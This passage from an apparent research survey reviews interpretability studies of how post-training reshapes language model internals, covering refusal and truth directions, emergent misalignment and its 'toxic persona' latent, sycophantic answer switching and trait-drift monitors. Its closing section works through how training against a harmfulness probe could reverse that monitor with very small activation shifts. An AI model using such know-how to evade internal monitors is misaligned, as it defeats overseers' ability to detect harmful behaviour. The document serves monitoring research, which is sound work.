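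Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, uses a similar swap to test whether tuned late layers depend on tuned early layers. Let Y(early, late) be the logit of the token that the tuned model prefers minus the logit of the one that the base model prefers, for a hybrid with the early layers of one model and the late layers of the other. Then

effect on the base state = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

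effect on the tuned state = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

and the interaction is the second effect minus the first. For OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned for mathematics, the effects on maths prompts were 3.43 and 3.28 logits. Its late layers worked just as well on the base model's activations as on its own. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average effects were 0.76 and 2.44, an interaction of 1.68. Most of what the late layers had learned there was useful only in combination with changes to earlier layers.

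Tuning can produce a positive interaction without creating a new mechanism, just by strengthening an old pathway. Suppose it raises the strength of an old feature from 1 to 3 and the weight that the late layers give it from 1 to 2. The effect of tuning the late layers is then 2 − 1 = 1 on the base state and 6 − 3 = 3 on the tuned state, so the interaction is 3 − 1 = 2.

Zhou also ran a controlled experiment in which models learned identical answers in formats such as JSON or XML. The format was specified by ordinary instructions in one version and by meaningless codes in the other. The codes raised the interaction by 5.6 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two models can therefore learn the same answers but split the computation differently between their layers.

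### Tasks the base model does badly

Llama-7B could already track entities fairly well before fine-tuning, which makes reuse more likely. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose mathematical tasks on which the base model does badly. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 9.9% to 69.7% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 500, and from 18.8% to 92.8% on least common multiples.

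They found circuits with a method called EAP-IG. For each edge, it takes the difference between the activations on a normal prompt and on an altered one, and multiplies this by the gradient of the loss, averaged over several points between the two. A large score means that the edge matters for the answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges at each checkpoint and computed

change rate = average of (edges that changed since the last checkpoint) / (edges in the initial circuit)

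with the same formula for nodes. In Pythia-1.4B, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes on three of the tasks. Edges also changed more than nodes in the two larger models they tried, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reconnecting existing components.

Part of that ratio could come from how the method counts changes. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If a circuit has 20 components and 100 edges, and every component swaps half of its edges, then 50 edges leave and 50 join, so the edge change rate is 100% and the node change rate is 0%. Small random changes in the scores near the 5% cut-off would produce the same pattern. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested how stable the edges are when they alter some of the prompts, but their change rates don't subtract that variation.

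An EAP-IG circuit can also matter no more to a task than randomly chosen components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied the method to checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. On one multiple-choice task late in training, removing the circuit of the top 10% of components did no more damage than removing random components of the same total size. Removing the top 30% did more damage than random removal, lowering accuracy to 28–30% rather than 38–63%.

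Wang, Hu and colleagues found better support for the edge changes when they used them to decide where to add LoRA capacity. Giving more capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed most raised accuracy on number sequences to 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they gave the same capacity to five random layers. The edge changes seem to identify where the model needs to learn.

Wang, Hu and colleagues' results don't really conflict with those of Prakash and colleagues. Both studies found that most of the old components remained in use. They differ on how much the connections changed, but they measured this differently, and Prakash and colleagues tested entity tracking in models tuned on arithmetic, while Wang, Hu and colleagues trained directly on the task they tested. Also, if a model gets 90% of its sums wrong before tuning, its circuit mostly produces wrong answers, so replacing that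 circuit doesn't mean the model has discarded a working method of addition. Applying one method to tasks that the base model does well, moderately and badly would be more informative.

### Heads that follow a user's hint

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced a mechanism through the stages of two realistic post-training pipelines. They studied multiple-choice questions that a model would otherwise answer correctly, but where the prompt hints at a wrong option, for instance with "I think the answer is B". Models often switch to that option. In three of five models, the researchers reversed 69–92% of these switches by restoring eight attention heads to the outputs those heads produce without the hint. Restoring random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

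In plain text, base models often abandon correct answers, and tuning significantly reduced this switching in four of six models. Base models rarely switch when the prompt is in chat format, but this is weak evidence that post-training causes the behaviour, because they also rarely answer correctly in that format and so have few correct answers to abandon.

Gupta and colleagues then copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the tuned model. The rate of switching hardly changed, so those weights don't account for the difference between the models. The difference could instead come from the inputs the heads receive from the tuned model's other layers. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints produced as much switching in chat format as Tülu's full supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples. In these lightly tuned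 models, the same eight heads reversed 54–73% of the switches. This is good evidence that tuning extended an existing mechanism to a new format, though it leaves a sizeable minority of switches unexplained.

Reinforcement learning, the last training stage, made hints (suggested answers) more effective in almost every comparison. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after this stage. This moved the effect of a hint 61–73% of the way to the other model's level. In Tülu, swapping some random sets of layers moved it about as far, but those sets included the layer with the main head that acts on the hint. New random sets without that layer moved it by less than 30%. Outside multiple-choice questions, the circuit played only a modest role in sycophancy.

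### A base-model direction for backtracking

Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they stop partway through a solution, write something like "Wait", and try another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this behaviour uses a representation from the base model. They ran reasoning texts through Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. In each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracks, then subtracted the overall average.

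The base model's direction and the reasoning model's direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack much more, about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Directions for other reasoning steps had much weaker effects, and the base model's direction didn't simply raise the probability of the word "wait".

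The base model already had a direction that can trigger backtracking, and tuning changed how the later layers respond to it. Ward and colleagues call this repurposing, but it could equally count as a new mechanism that takes an old feature as input.

Although the direction can control backtracking, it doesn't reliably detect it. It is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals the mechanism combines, but they tested only one reasoning model.

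### Persona features in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for the cause using an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the GPT-4o base model.

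"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared each sparse autoencoder latent's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning of GPT-4o, and selected the 1,000 latents that had increased most. It then added each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations to see which ones made the model misaligned. The latent with the strongest effect, which the paper calls the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction made GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them much less malicious.

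The researchers propose that pretraining teaches the model many kinds of character, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to fit the bad advice. The steering results in both directions support this. But the search used an SAE trained on the base model, so it could not have found a feature that fine-tuning created. The fine-tuning was also brief, at 6,000 examples per dataset. The researchers note that longer post-training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

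The latent's average activation also perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the others in the main comparison. With only 5% bad training data, this activation had already clearly risen, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. None of the fine-tuning objectives included the latent's activation.

### How DPO reduces toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They trained on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and the model's average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. To see how, they split each MLP's output into contributions from its neurons:

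MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

Here σ is the neuron's activation function, which is close to zero for negative inputs. The key vector kᵢ determines when neuron i fires, and the value vector vᵢ is what it adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose value vectors promote insults and swear words. DPO barely changed these vectors or the model's other parameters, all of which had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before DPO.

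The input to the toxic neurons had changed. Many small weight changes in earlier layers added up to an offset in the residual stream, which moved it away from the region where those neurons fire. For instance, a neuron with k = (1, 0) has an input of 0.5 when x = (0.5, 2). If earlier layers add (−0.4, 0), the input falls to 0.1 while k and v stay the same.

Lee and colleagues then multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. This shows that the toxic neurons still work, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active, because larger key vectors might have made the original model more toxic as well.

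In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much of DPO's effect on toxicity comes from changes in the activations of toxic neurons. They took the model from before DPO and set only those neurons to their average activations after DPO. In GPT-2 medium, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465 on their measure, while full DPO lowered it to 0.210. The toxic neurons therefore account for 24% of the reduction (0.080/0.335). The share was 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

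Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts in neurons throughout the MLPs. Some neurons that push towards toxicity became less active, and some that push away from it became more active. Setting all the neurons that had moved in a helpful direction to their new averages reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, and by more in two models. This group contains over half of all the neurons and leaves out those that moved the wrong way, so it isn't surprising that adjusting it can work better than DPO. The result shows that the effect is spread across many neurons, but it gives little evidence about what those neurons compute.

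The two studies agree that DPO left the toxic neurons in place and barely changed the weights. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is the reason, and that its absence may explain why Jain and colleagues found localised wrappers instead. But the penalty applies to output probabilities rather than weights, and the weights may also have moved so little because training stopped after about 6,000 pairs.

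For a toxicity readout, the offset matters more than the dispute about neurons. Lee and colleagues found that the offset was similar across prompts. If part of it lies along the readout's direction, all the scores shift by about the same amount, so a fixed threshold is no longer right, as in case D of the earlier table.

### What re-weighting means in each study

All these results could support the claim that post-training re-weights mechanisms learned in pretraining, but the claim means something different in each case. The studies also differ in whether they could have found a new mechanism if there had been one.

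| Study | What re-weighting would mean | Could it have detected a new mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | A small step added to an old computation | Yes, especially in Tracr models, whose original program is known |
| Prakash and colleagues | The same heads doing the same jobs better, with more heads helping | Partly; it searched for new heads but left all MLPs in place |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Old components with new connections | Yes, but noise could also look like new connections |
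| Gupta and colleagues | Old heads affecting the answer in a new format, or more strongly | Partly; one could be behind the switches that the old heads don't explain |
| Ward and colleagues | An old direction with a new effect on behaviour | It found a new use of an old direction, but didn't search for new directions |
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | Old features firing more strongly | No; the dictionary came from the base model |
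| Lee and colleagues | Old neurons firing less because their input has moved | Partly; it traced the offset but focused on neurons already linked to toxicity |
| Yang and colleagues | Small shifts in the activations of most MLP neurons | Not reliably; it measured how much neurons contribute, not what they compute together |

The two studies best able to detect a new mechanism both found more than a change in the strength of existing ones, at least under some conditions. Jain and colleagues saw the computation change when there was no shortcut and the learning rate was higher, and Wang, Hu and colleagues found new connections on tasks that the base model did badly. The persona study gives one of the clearest accounts of reuse, but it could not have detected a new feature. There is good evidence that models reuse old mechanisms after brief tuning and for behaviour the base model already partly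 had, but these experiments provide much less evidence about long reinforcement learning runs that teach a model to do something it previously couldn't.

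## Which directions move, at which layers and under which training

Post-training changes the directions for some concepts much more than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two directions between base and post-trained models, one for whether a statement is true and one for refusing a request. The truth direction stayed almost the same, while the refusal direction changed a lot.

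### Truthfulness

The truth direction in each model was the difference between its mean activations on true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on false ones, taken at the last token of the statement. The three models were the Llama-3.1-8B base model, Meta's Instruct version, and a Tülu 3 version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Their truth directions had high cosine similarities with one another.

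They then tested two readouts on each tuned model: the original readout, which uses the base model's direction, and a refitted readout from the tuned model itself. They fitted both on five datasets and tested them on a sixth.

| Test statements | SFT model, refitted | SFT model, original | Instruct model, refitted | Instruct model, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 84.5% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
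| Spanish translations | 98.5% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.0% | 93.1% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 96.0% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 94.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The original readout was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the refitted one, and often slightly better. Accuracy depends on a threshold as well as on the ranking, so a large offset along the truth direction would probably have shown up here too, unless the researchers centred each model's activations first. Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

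The direction also kept its effect on behaviour. Adding or subtracting it can switch a model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 in the Instruct model, and the Instruct model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88.

In a related experiment, Du, Li and colleagues copied activations between base and tuned models as the models judged whether statements were true. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but the reverse often failed. This suggests that the tuned model can still use the base model's representation of a fact, but that tuning also adds a new one the base model can't use.

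### Refusal

The refusal direction is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing it from the activations tested whether the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and adding it tested whether the model started refusing harmless ones. In Llama, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned models. The table shows how often each tuned model refused.

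| Tuned model | Harmful requests, no change | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests, own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tülu SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B Chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

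The base direction clearly failed to transfer in Llama Instruct and Gemma. The results for Qwen and the Tülu model support the paper's conclusion of limited transfer less clearly. In Qwen, removing the base direction eliminated most refusals. In the Tülu model, adding it produced refusals on 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% in the base model.

Why might refusal be the exception? One reason is that the base model hardly does it. Llama's base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests probably reflects what the requests are about more than any decision to refuse. After tuning, the same calculation picks up both. Suppose the first coordinate represents harmful content and the second a decision to refuse. The difference of means might then go from (3, 0) to (3, 6), and the cosine between the two is

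3 / √(3² + 6²) = 0.45

although the representation of harmful content hasn't changed at all. Adding the base direction would have no effect on refusal if later layers only used the second coordinate. A readout for harmful content could still work as well as before, so the refusal result isn't evidence against monitoring harmfulness with an old readout.

The truth and refusal directions were also measured at different positions. The truth direction comes from the end of an ordinary statement. For refusal, the researchers searched for the most effective layer and token near the end of the prompt, where the chat template is. In Llama, they chose the fourth-last token for the base model, the second-last for the Tülu model and the last for the Instruct model. Vectors from different tokens could have a low cosine similarity even within a single model. The choice of token can't explain everything,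 because in Gemma they used the same layer and the last token for both models, and transfer still failed.

A fairer comparison would measure harmfulness on the words of the request, at the same token in both models, and measure the decision to refuse separately. If I had to guess from these results, I would say the harmfulness direction moves much less than the refusal direction.

### Supervised fine-tuning on four tasks

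In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra measured how drift varies with depth by fine-tuning four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, one each on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples and the last had 50. Chopra ran held-out examples through each copy before and after training, and compared the model's activations and the latents of a frozen SAE with 262,144 entries. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the values before and after training.

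| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, latents | Layer 13, activations | Layer 13, latents | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

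Both measures changed most at layer 22, the deepest of the three. A cosine of 0.96 means the activations were not especially stable, since two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 28% of their length. This weakens Chopra's interpretation of the gap between the two measures as a sign that stable activations hide large changes in meaning.

Activations also tend to share a large common component that raises the cosine but carries little information about the text. If an activation goes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine is 0.98, even though the second coordinate has changed sign. An SAE subtracts an offset before encoding, which can remove the common component and expose the sign change. Small changes can also switch latents near their thresholds on or off, as with TopK. The study has no random-noise baseline, so it is unclear how much of the fall in latent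 similarity is specific to fine-tuning.

To find the main directions of drift, Chopra subtracted the old activations from the new ones and computed the principal components of the differences. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68–89% of the variance, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest direction accounted for only 17–33%. This matters for a readout w, because its score on a fixed text changes by

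w · (new activation − old activation)

If drift is concentrated in one direction, a readout nearly perpendicular to that direction will hardly change. At layer 22 the drift is spread across many directions, so checking the readout against only one of them doesn't show that the readout is stable. The analysis also subtracts the average drift first, so it can't detect an offset shared by all tokens, and such an offset could make a fixed threshold fail.

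The paper claims that safety training acts unusually early in the network, but neither its counts of disrupted latents nor the similarities in the table support this. The refusal task had 30 disrupted latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task had more at layer 7 than at layer 22. However, the method selects ten latents for each direction it flags as unusual, so these counts only mean that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities show that, at layer 7, the refusal task changed the activations less than inference or mathematics did, and its latents changed about as much as those of the mathematics task.

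### Trait directions during fine-tuning

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked fixed directions for seven traits instead of looking for the directions that moved most. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. To find each direction, they wrote five system prompts that expressed the trait and five that contradicted it, combined them with 30 questions, and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token of the prompt. They did this once, before fine-tuning, in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

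Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and computed

drift in a trait = (average activation now − average activation before) · trait direction

This gives seven numbers per checkpoint. In the calibration runs, a single combination of the traits explained 78.6% of the variation in drift, with harmlessness and helpfulness falling as power-seeking rose. Some of this could be due to overlap between the trait directions, but after the researchers corrected for the overlap, one combination still explained 67–98% of the variation within each model.

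Harmless training also moved the models along this combination. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on mathematics and fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused drift in almost the same direction but by different amounts. The researchers also trained models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For Llama, the drift from the sensible answers was 72% as large as the drift from the dangerous ones. But models trained on the sensible answers gave misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4–26.4% for those trained on the dangerous ones.

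An alarm set to trigger when the harmlessness score falls below a fixed value could therefore go off after harmless training. Nghiem and colleagues instead trained a regression model for each language model to predict its rate of misaligned answers from all seven numbers. On new datasets, the regressions missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. With seven random directions, they missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of directions matters.

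This is encouraging for the original readouts, because the directions stayed fixed throughout. But the result is for the seven scores combined, after researchers calibrated them on runs whose misalignment rates they already knew, so it doesn't show that each score kept its meaning. The average projection along a direction can change because all activations have shifted, because the model uses the trait more strongly, or because something unrelated now has a component along that direction.

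The main experiments used LoRA. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.93, but it missed about 22% of the dangerous ones at the threshold calibrated for LoRA. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. None of the training losses included the trait scores, and it is still unknown whether the same pattern holds under reinforcement learning.

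### One dictionary across a reinforcement learning run

The most detailed evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Du, Tang and colleagues, whose method, Fixed-SAE Track, uses the pooled SAE described earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. The model received the reward only when it gave a correct answer inside a specified wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. They saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps and measured latents at the last token of the prompt.

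The overlap between the latents active in the starting model and those active in the current checkpoint fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. The SAE allows 32 active latents per token, so an overlap of 0.716 means that about 27 of the 32 are the same. Most of the change in strength was in roughly ten latents.

Drift was much larger near the output. The researchers trained a separate dictionary at each of five layers and recorded the largest change in any latent's mean activation:

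| Layer | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drift | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

The comparison between layers is more useful than the absolute values, since elsewhere the paper reports drifts as large as 0.81 for individual latents. Drift inevitably grows somewhat with depth, because changes accumulate in the residual stream. About twice as many layers have contributed at layer 27 as at layer 13, so steady accumulation would roughly double the drift, but the measured drift rose by a factor of 4.6. Either the late layers changed more, or they amplified changes from earlier ones.

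The latents that became stronger mostly fire on arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of reasoning steps. Latents for the people, objects and units in a problem became weaker. Du, Tang and colleagues tested whether the strengthened latents cause the improvement by adding those latents' directions to the starting model's activations at layer 27. They measured accuracy with and without requiring the answer to be in the wrapper.

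| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Uses the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with added directions | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the directions reproduced the gain on the rewarded measure, and adding random directions didn't. But most of that gain comes from presenting answers in the required format. The differences in the middle column are well within the paper's confidence intervals, so this test gives little information about reasoning.

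Reasoning improved more slowly than formatting. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, while use of the wrapper rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. About 86% of the strengthening of latents happened in the first 50 steps, mostly in formatting latents.

They also found a small set of latents that matter for arithmetic. Removing these from the trained model lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, whereas removing formatting latents changed it by less than one point. But setting the arithmetic latents to a high value in the starting model recovered only 6 of the about 34 points gained through training. The trained model keeps these latents active while it writes a solution, but in the starting model they fade. Reinforcement learning may have changed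 how the model sustains a computation, a change that a fixed direction can't reproduce.

Other results support the view that short reinforcement learning runs mostly draw out existing abilities. After training, a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved 29 problems it had initially got wrong, but before training it could already solve each of them at least once in 64 attempts. In another test, a few worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy on school mathematics from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved without examples. The examples and the training also changed the latents in partly similar ways, with a correlation of 0.46.

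These results don't rule out new features, because the dictionary left 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained at the start and 54% at the end. The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, which may have made many of the larger changes. Du, Tang and colleagues designed a synthetic benchmark with known features to test whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but they report no results from it.

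### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning appears to change far fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6–15% for supervised fine-tuning.

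Part of this difference comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with few digits of precision. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00003 disappears when the weight is stored. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in the more precise float32 format. The models performed identically, but the weight updates were no longer sparse.

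The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which can hide real changes in very small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight, and still found that far more weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning (36–92%) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.6–18.8%). For two models trained on mathematics from the same base, Qwen3-14B, the figures were 68.3% and 18.8%, respectively.

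Zhu and colleagues argue that the sparsity reflects a real bias toward changing certain weights. Five reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer the overlap was about 0.58, compared with 0.37–0.47 expected by chance. Reinforcement learning also rotated the main directions of the weight matrices less than supervised fine-tuning did. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) instead describes different reinforcement learning runs as finding different shortcuts, while supervised runs converge on shared directions. Both accounts could be right, since two runs can change the same weights in different ways.

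Even a truly sparse update could move many features. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread over nearly all weight matrices and had almost full rank, so they weren't confined to a few directions. *Sparsity Curse* reports that the number of changed weights grows as reinforcement learning continues.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning changed the model's output probabilities less, as measured by KL divergence, and did less damage to its other abilities, even without a KL penalty.

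A small example shows why. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer can simply remove the wrong one and keep the ratio between the others, giving 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence from the starting model is then

0.8 log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) = log 2 = 0.69

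Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always use the second answer would raise that answer's probability from 0.1 to 1, a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30. This model has moved much further than the first, although both are always correct.

The source of the training answers seems to matter more than the algorithm. In the mathematics experiment, the supervised examples came from another model, DeepSeek R1. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on correct answers it had written itself, the result resembled that of reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern in the weights. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left about 91% of them unchanged, compared with only about 7% after DPO on unfamiliar data.

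Shenfeld and colleagues ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the models and measured whether the paragraphs whose internal representations were close to each other before training stayed close afterwards. On this measure, where 1 means no change, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues, using crosscoders, also found larger internal changes after supervised fine-tuning.

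A similarity of 0.94 doesn't guarantee that a readout from the original model will still work. The measure uses only the inner products between activations, which stay the same if training rotates all the activations together. The similarity would then be exactly 1, but the readout could fail completely. The low score for supervised fine-tuning does show a change beyond a rotation, but not which concepts it affected.

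KL divergence isn't a good substitute for measuring activations. In a small image-classification experiment, it predicted the loss of old abilities much better (R² = 0.96) than the size of the change in activations did (R² of 0.52–0.55). The relationship between activation changes and forgetting also differed between training methods. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular readout of the activations still works.

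### Evidence on the RLHF step

Very little of this evidence isolates RLHF. Most of the reinforcement learning experiments reward correct answers to mathematics problems instead of using a reward model trained on human preferences. Comparisons between base and chat models include preference training, but they combine it with supervised fine-tuning and often other stages.

Du, Li and colleagues compare a base model, an SFT model and an Instruct model, which is close to a comparison by stage. They suggest that DPO may have reduced the Instruct model's tendency to refuse, because adding the base model's refusal direction affected it much less than the SFT model. But the SFT model comes from Tülu and the Instruct model from Meta, so they differ in their supervised data as well as in their later training stages. The comparison does show that supervised fine-tuning alone can produce a refusal direction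 that works in a fully tuned model. Removing the Tülu model's direction from Meta's model lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests.

The Tülu 3 checkpoints from before and after DPO isolate one stage of preference training. Mukherjee and colleagues found that this stage left 81.4% of the weights in the 8B model and 95.2% in the 70B model unchanged, within a fixed tolerance, but those figures don't show which features moved. The studies of DPO and toxicity by Lee, Yang and their colleagues examined the model's internals across a single stage, but they covered only one behaviour, and DPO doesn't use a separate reward model.

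Open model families such as Tülu and OLMo allow a better test because their developers publish checkpoints from several stages of the same pipeline. One could run the same labelled texts through the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints and fit a difference-of-means direction at the same layer and token in each. After each stage, one could measure the angle between the old and new directions, the original readout's AUROC and its detection rate at the old threshold. Together, these measurements would distinguish a rotation from an offset and show which stage caused it.

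## Whether ordinary stability implies stability under targeted pressure

Most of the evidence so far comes from training whose loss did not include any readout's score. A developer who wants to train against the harmfulness readout might still rely on that evidence, with an argument like this:

1. Post-training leaves most features in place.
2. Whatever keeps them in place also acts when the readout's score is part of the objective.
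3. So the readout will stay valid when a developer trains against it.

The evidence for premise 1 is fairly good, at least for brief tuning and with exceptions such as refusal. Premise 2 is doubtful because ordinary training doesn't test it.

### What could hold a feature in place

The best argument for premise 2 starts from how little fine-tuning usually changes a model. Reinforcement learning often uses a KL penalty or a trust region, which limits how far each update can change the output probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning relies on small learning rates, early stopping or LoRA. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) lists these limits. All of them would still apply if a developer added a readout's score to the loss.

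Later layers also use the harm direction. If they depend on it to produce refusals, or just to predict the next word, moving it would increase the task loss, and the gradient would push it back.

Finally, the model can lower its score more easily by writing fewer harmful answers. Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) argues that gradient descent generally finds the easiest solution. On this view, a readout only has to be harder to break than the desired behaviour is to learn.

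A result from Shenfeld and colleagues complicates the point about small updates. In a small image-classification task, they calculated which correct labelling was closest to the starting model's own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on that labelling preserved old abilities even better than reinforcement learning did. The model stayed close to its starting point because a nearby solution met the training target. If the objective includes a readout, the nearest solution might change the readout's score and little else.

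### A small average movement can reverse one readout

Suppose the activations at a layer have 4,096 dimensions and a total variance of 10,000. The readout is v·x, where v has length 1, and harmful answers score 4 higher than safe ones on average. If the variance is the same in every direction, the standard deviation along v is √(10,000/4,096) = 1.56, and the readout's AUROC is Φ(4/(1.56√2)) = 0.96.

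Now move every harmful answer's activation by −4 along v and every safe one's by +4. Harmful answers score 4 lower than safe ones, and the AUROC drops to 0.04. Each activation has moved a squared distance of 4² = 16, which is only

16 / 10,000 = 0.16%

of the variance. In the ordinary transfer tests, reconstruction got worse by 7–9%. That figure measures a dictionary's error and not how far activations moved, but an average on that scale clearly can't rule out a reversal that costs 0.16%.

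Readouts may survive ordinary training because little of the movement it causes falls along any one direction. Using the same numbers, suppose tuning moves each activation a squared distance of 800, or 8% of the variance, in a random direction. The expected squared movement along v is 800/4,096 ≈ 0.2, so a typical movement along v is 0.44, about a ninth of the gap between harmful and safe answers. Real tuning doesn't move activations at random, but v is still one direction among thousands. Training that targets v could reverse the readout with a fiftieth of the total squared distance.

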